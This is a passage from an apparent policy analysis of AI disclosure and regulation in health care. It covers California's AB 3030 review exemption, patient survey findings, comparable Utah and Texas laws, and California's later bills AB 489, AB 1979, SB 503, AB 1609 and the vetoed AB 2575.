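Pew did not ask separately about AI drafts that a doctor has checked. Some respondents may have pictured a chatbot working alone, and might have cared less about a draft their doctor had read and corrected. But the main question was about a provider "using AI", which suggests a clinician working with a tool rather than being replaced by one. The answers can fairly be read as support for some notice on reviewed messages, but they do not show how much support there is.

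Only 16 percent of Pew's respondents said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 46 percent were not sure. AB 3030 had been in force for almost 18 months at the time of the survey, but the sample was national, so the figure cannot show whether Californians were better informed. Yam and colleagues also found that 63 percent wanted more say over whether providers use AI. AB 3030 does not give patients a right to refuse AI, even when it requires a disclaimer.

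Californians wanted similar things in focus groups held in the spring of 2025, a few months after the law took effect. The California Health Care Foundation's *What Californians Are Saying About AI in Health Care* describes 16 groups with 172 patients. Many wanted to hear about AI in advance or during the visit, and most wanted to be able to opt out, though many said they probably wouldn't. They were more comfortable when they understood that AI supported their clinicians and did not replace them. Black participants were especially skeptical, and many described having been dismissed or misdiagnosed.

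The foundation, a nonprofit philanthropy, cautions that the focus groups do not represent all Californians. But focus groups are good for learning why people want something, and the reasons these participants gave weigh against the exemption. If patients are reassured to learn that a clinician is in charge, a clinic has little reason to worry about telling them that AI drafted a message and their doctor checked it. The foundation recommended telling patients where humans are involved and where they oversee the AI, much as the label that the Senate deleted would have done.

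None of this research measured the effect of AB 3030. That would require comparing what patients of California clinics understood and did before and after January 2025, or comparing clinics that label reviewed messages with those that do not. It would also help to know whether labels discourage doctors from using AI drafts, as the medical associations feared. UC San Diego Health has labeled its drafts for years and still uses them, but it is only one institution, and an unusually committed one.

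On the present evidence, the April rule looks better than the exemption that replaced it. Patients say they want to be told, disclosure lowers their satisfaction only slightly, and clinicians' review is not reliable enough to make disclosure irrelevant. The wording would need care, because a patient who reads "reviewed by a human" may think her doctor checked every line. Most of the physicians in the simulation would have sent her a message with that label and a serious error in it.

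## Whether disclosure is enough: Utah's law and California's later health-AI laws

Even the April rule would only have given patients more information about who wrote a message, without making the message any safer. California's legislators spent much of 2025 and 2026 debating the separate question of whether the law should also govern what AI does in care.

### The two positions

On one view, requiring disclosure is proportionate. A notice costs little, clinicians stay free to choose their tools, and malpractice suits and licensing boards already deal with bad care. Legislators also don't have to decide which uses of a fast-changing technology are safe. Hospitals have seldom made the case for disclosure in these terms, but they have argued against going much further. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a letter to the Senate's health committee, describes AI as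 a tool that improves care when clinicians stay at the forefront.

On the other view, a notice gives patients little they can act on, because they still cannot tell whether the message is right. Much clinical AI never writes to patients, so AB 3030 does not cover it. The California Nurses Association, a nurses' union, wanted limits on the work AI does, arguing in its fact sheet *A.B. 1979* (2026) that AI should not perform activities that need a licensed professional's clinical judgment.

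California's legislature more or less holds both views. Its later health-AI laws leave AB 3030 in place and borrow some of its definitions.

### Disclosure in Utah and Texas

Utah's SB 149 took effect on 1 May 2024, eight months before AB 3030, and is not limited to medicine. Under the original law, people in licensed occupations, including doctors and nurses, had to disclose prominently whenever someone was interacting with generative AI as part of the licensed service. Other businesses covered by the state's consumer protection laws had to disclose this only if the person asked.

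SB 226 narrowed both duties in May 2025. A licensed professional now must volunteer the disclosure only in a high-risk interaction. The definition refers to collecting sensitive information, such as health or financial data, and to giving personalized advice, including medical advice, that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. Other businesses need only say whether they are using AI when asked a clear and unambiguous question. Businesses are also safe from enforcement if their AI clearly identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout.

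Most conversations about health will count as high-risk, so patients lost less from this than it might seem. A chatbot no longer has to disclose that it is AI when it gives a dermatologist's opening hours, but it does when it discusses a mole. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and breaking an order can cost up to $5,000.

Utah's law has no exemption for reviewed messages, but it defines generative AI to include only systems that work with limited or no human oversight, and its duties apply only when a person interacts with the AI. A portal message that a doctor has read, corrected and sent would probably fall outside the law, so the result is much the same as in California. Utah's law may be stricter with careless reviewers, since a regulator could call a four-second glance "limited" oversight.

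Texas treats review and disclosure as separate duties. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner may use AI to help with a diagnosis if she reviews the records it creates, and she must also tell her patients that she uses it. A second Texas law, HB 149, requires health care providers to disclose AI used in a service or treatment by the day the care begins, except in emergencies. California's AB 3030 covers messages rather than diagnosis, so the comparison is inexact, but it does not require disclosure when a doctor has checked an AI-written message.

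### What AI may claim to be

California's next step stayed close to disclosure. Older laws make it a crime for unlicensed people to use titles and terms that belong to health professionals. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), written by Assemblymember Mia Bonta and in force since January 2026, applies those restrictions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. It also bars AI from implying that a licensed human is providing its advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the licensing boards enforce the law.

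AB 489 therefore covers developers, whom AB 3030 does not regulate, and health apps that no clinic runs. A clinic that named its chatbot "Dr. Rivera" could violate AB 489 even if it displayed the disclaimer AB 3030 requires. But AB 489 only restricts how the AI is presented, so a chatbot labeled as a chatbot can give bad advice without violating it.

### What AI may do

AB 1979, also by Bonta, goes further. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, along with the two other laws described in Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

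The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), puts two main duties on the same providers as AB 3030. First, when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, the provider must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed clinician "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Such systems use AI to produce predictions, recommendations or analyses that help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Second, providers may not use AI to perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

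The prohibition partly restates existing law. Staff of the Medical Board of California pointed out that only a licensed natural person may practice medicine in the state, so AI was never allowed to diagnose or treat patients. AB 1979 makes the hospital or clinic that deploys the system responsible, which is useful because prosecuting the software would make no sense.

The first duty became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the April version banned using AI to replace a licensed professional's judgment, including in educating patients about their health problems. The committee proposed instead banning clinical decisions based solely on a decision support system's output. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators added the words "reasonable steps"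 and then dropped the ban on decisions based solely on AI.

They also changed a requirement that the clinician "exercises" judgment to one that she "retains the ability" to exercise it. That edit brings back the problem with AB 3030's review exemption, because a doctor who approves forty AI recommendations in ten minutes is still able to disagree with any of them. A regulator might argue that a hospital setting such a pace has not taken reasonable steps, but the law does not make that clear.

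In her statement for the bill, Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they worked with a systematically biased model. She concluded that having a human in the loop "is not a panacea". This is a good reason to regulate the systems as well as the people who check them, though AB 1979 relies mostly on human review.

AB 1979's enforcement provisions are weaker than its duties suggest. Physicians answer to the medical boards, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practicing without a license. The April version specified how the bill would be enforced against hospitals and clinics, but the final text names no penalty for them, though it preserves regulators' other powers. A hospital that made it hard for nurses to overrule an AI might therefore risk less under AB 1979 than it would under AB 3030 for leaving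 out a disclaimer.

AB 1979 also covers what happens to patients' information, a concern that Calderon raised in 2024 and AB 3030 did not address. Businesses offering health care chatbots to consumers will have to follow California's medical confidentiality law, which restricts selling medical information or using it for marketing. The rule applies only to chatbots marketed as supporting health services, so a general-purpose chatbot would seem to fall outside it, even when people ask it about their symptoms.

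### Bias and access to a person

Disclosure is least useful against bias, because a patient sees only her own care. The committee's analysis describes a tool from the health care company Optum that rated Black patients as lower risk than white patients who were equally likely to have bad outcomes. The tool predicted costs instead of needs, and the health system had historically spent less on Black patients. Notifying each patient would not have revealed the bias, which showed up only when researchers compared groups.

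SB 503, by Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, addresses this kind of problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) traced the bill to the state's reparations task force. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers and the providers who use their systems must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support systems with a known or foreseeable risk of biased effects. Developers must try to reduce that risk and must give providers documents on the systems' training data, testing and limitations. Providers must monitor the systems regularly and take proportionate steps to reduce the risk themselves.

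SB 503 has no designated enforcer and sets no penalty, although complying with it is no defense to a discrimination claim. It also excludes appointment management that does not require a license, so it probably would not cover a tool like one that legislative committee staff described. That algorithm, at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted which patients would miss appointments so that the clinic could double-book their slots, and it double-booked marginalized patients more often.

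The third law, AB 1609 by Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, covers customer service at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses must disclose that a customer service chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would probably be misled. They must also make a good faith effort to connect customers who ask for a person to one within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

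Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything patients would contact them about, including care, scheduling and billing. The exemption names only hospitals, so a very large medical group that doesn't run any might have to comply. AB 3030 still requires contact instructions on unreviewed clinical messages, but it sets no time limit for an answer, so a patient asking a hospital about a biopsy may have a weaker claim to a prompt human reply than a customer disputing a phone bill.

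### The bill Newsom vetoed

AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, began as the most direct extension of AB 3030, which requires providers to tell patients only that AI wrote a message. The April version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), would have required providers to give workers using an AI tool, or patients it might affect, details including its developer, its funding source, its known risks, the data behind it and how it produced its results.

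The amended versions of the bill in CalMatters (2026) first limited these disclosures to clinicians and other users, then made them available only on request, and finally removed them all. The bill that reached Newsom would not have given patients any more information.

AB 2575 kept two other provisions. One would have barred employers from punishing a clinician solely for overriding a decision support system or for relying on one. The other would have barred the developer of a system that harmed a patient, or the hospital that deployed it, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that ends the earlier party's liability. California law already stops defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill would also have stopped them from shifting all the blame to the nurse or doctor, though they could still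 have argued that the clinician shared the fault.

That provision might have mattered for AB 3030's reviewed messages. Suppose a doctor missed a dangerous error in an AI draft, as most did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, and the patient sued the drafting tool's developer. The developer might argue that the doctor's review relieved it of responsibility. AB 2575 would have barred that argument if a court treated the tool as a decision support system.

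Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. He objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). Bihorac noted that Newsom did not discuss the liability provision.

Newsom's objection has some merit, but legislators had tried to address it. The final text would have required the Commissioner to decide only why the employer acted, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. In practice the two questions can be hard to separate, because a hospital would usually claim that it fired a nurse for poor care. His objection is also no reason to reject the liability provision, which courts would have applied.

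### Who took which side

Hospitals and physicians were neutral on AB 3030 once it had the review exemption, but groups representing both opposed AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored. The California Medical Association opposed AB 1979 in April. The Medical Board's analysis of the 2 July text did not list the association as an opponent, but it did list groups representing radiologists, dentists and physician practices. The Hospital Association and Kaiser Permanente opposed the bill unless it was amended. Epic, whose software drafts many of the replies that AB 3030 exempts, opposed it outright.

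The difference arises because a hospital could comply with AB 3030 by having clinicians read drafts they had to open anyway, while AB 1979 could rule out some uses of AI altogether. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, an alert for the Hospital Association, Farouk complained that the bill failed to set apart AI that merely informs clinical decisions. The enacted version partly addresses his complaint by letting AI inform care and banning it only from doing licensed work on its own. After 2 July, legislators also narrowed the definition of decision support to exclude scheduling and patient education that need no license. The association does not seem to have said publicly whether this satisfied it.

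The Medical Board supported AB 3030 but stayed neutral on AB 1979. Its staff expected only minor costs from the later bill, unless the Board had to go to court for an injunction.

SB 503 was less divisive than AB 2575. The California Hospital Association listed its position on an earlier version as "Support if Amended" and commented that federal law already required providers to do what the bill would require. The Assembly passed the bill 70 to 1. Both the hospital and medical associations opposed AB 2575. The California Hospital Association's coalition letter to senators, *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), states that providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make decisions. If so, protecting clinicians who overrule AI should place little burden on hospitals, though the liability provision might burden them more.

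Nurses celebrated both bills when they passed. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union's president, Sandy Reding, said nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the signings left the unions fairly content. They had won seven of the nine AI bills they wanted, and both losses concerned health care.

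### One chatbot message under the main laws

| Law | Who is bound | Trigger | Effect of clinician review | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices, group practices | Generative AI produces a message with patient clinical information | Removes the disclaimer and contact instructions | State health department; medical boards |
| Utah SB 149, as amended by SB 226 | Licensed professionals; other businesses if asked | High-risk interaction with generative AI | No exemption, but real oversight may take the AI outside the definition | Division of Consumer Protection |
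| Texas SB 1188 | Health care practitioners | Use of AI for diagnosis | Required, and disclosure still applies | Attorney General; licensing agencies |
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | AI implies that it is a licensed clinician | No exemption | Licensing boards |
| California AB 1979 (2027) | Same providers as AB 3030 | AI informs care or does licensed work | Can keep AI from acting independently | Medical boards; licensing boards for unlicensed practice |
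| California SB 503 (2027) | Developers; same providers as AB 3030 | Decision support system with a risk of bias | No exemption | None named |
| California AB 1609 (2027) | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Customer service chatbot, or a request for a person | Not relevant | Public prosecutors |

Suppose that in 2027 a small California clinic's chatbot tells a patient about her high blood sugar and no clinician reads the message. AB 3030 requires the disclaimer throughout the chat and a way to reach a person. AB 489 adds no requirement unless the chatbot presents itself as a nurse or doctor, and the clinic is too small for AB 1609 to apply. In Utah, the chatbot would have to identify itself before the conversation began. In Texas, SB 1188 would require a practitioner who was using the chatbot to help diagnose the patient to review the records it created.

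SB 503 probably does not apply if the chatbot only offers general education. If it also rates how soon patients need to be seen, the clinic may have to check whether the chatbot's advice is less urgent for some groups than for others.

Under AB 1979, the answer depends on what the chatbot tells her. The law allows automated messages about updates to a patient's record and help with finding information, so the chatbot can probably report the number and the normal range. Telling her that she has diabetes and should double her medication is a doctor's work, and no disclaimer would make it lawful for the chatbot. Explaining what the result means for her falls between the two. The April version would have come close to forbidding that explanation, through its example about educating patients. Under the enacted law, the clinic has to work out whether the explanation requires a license.
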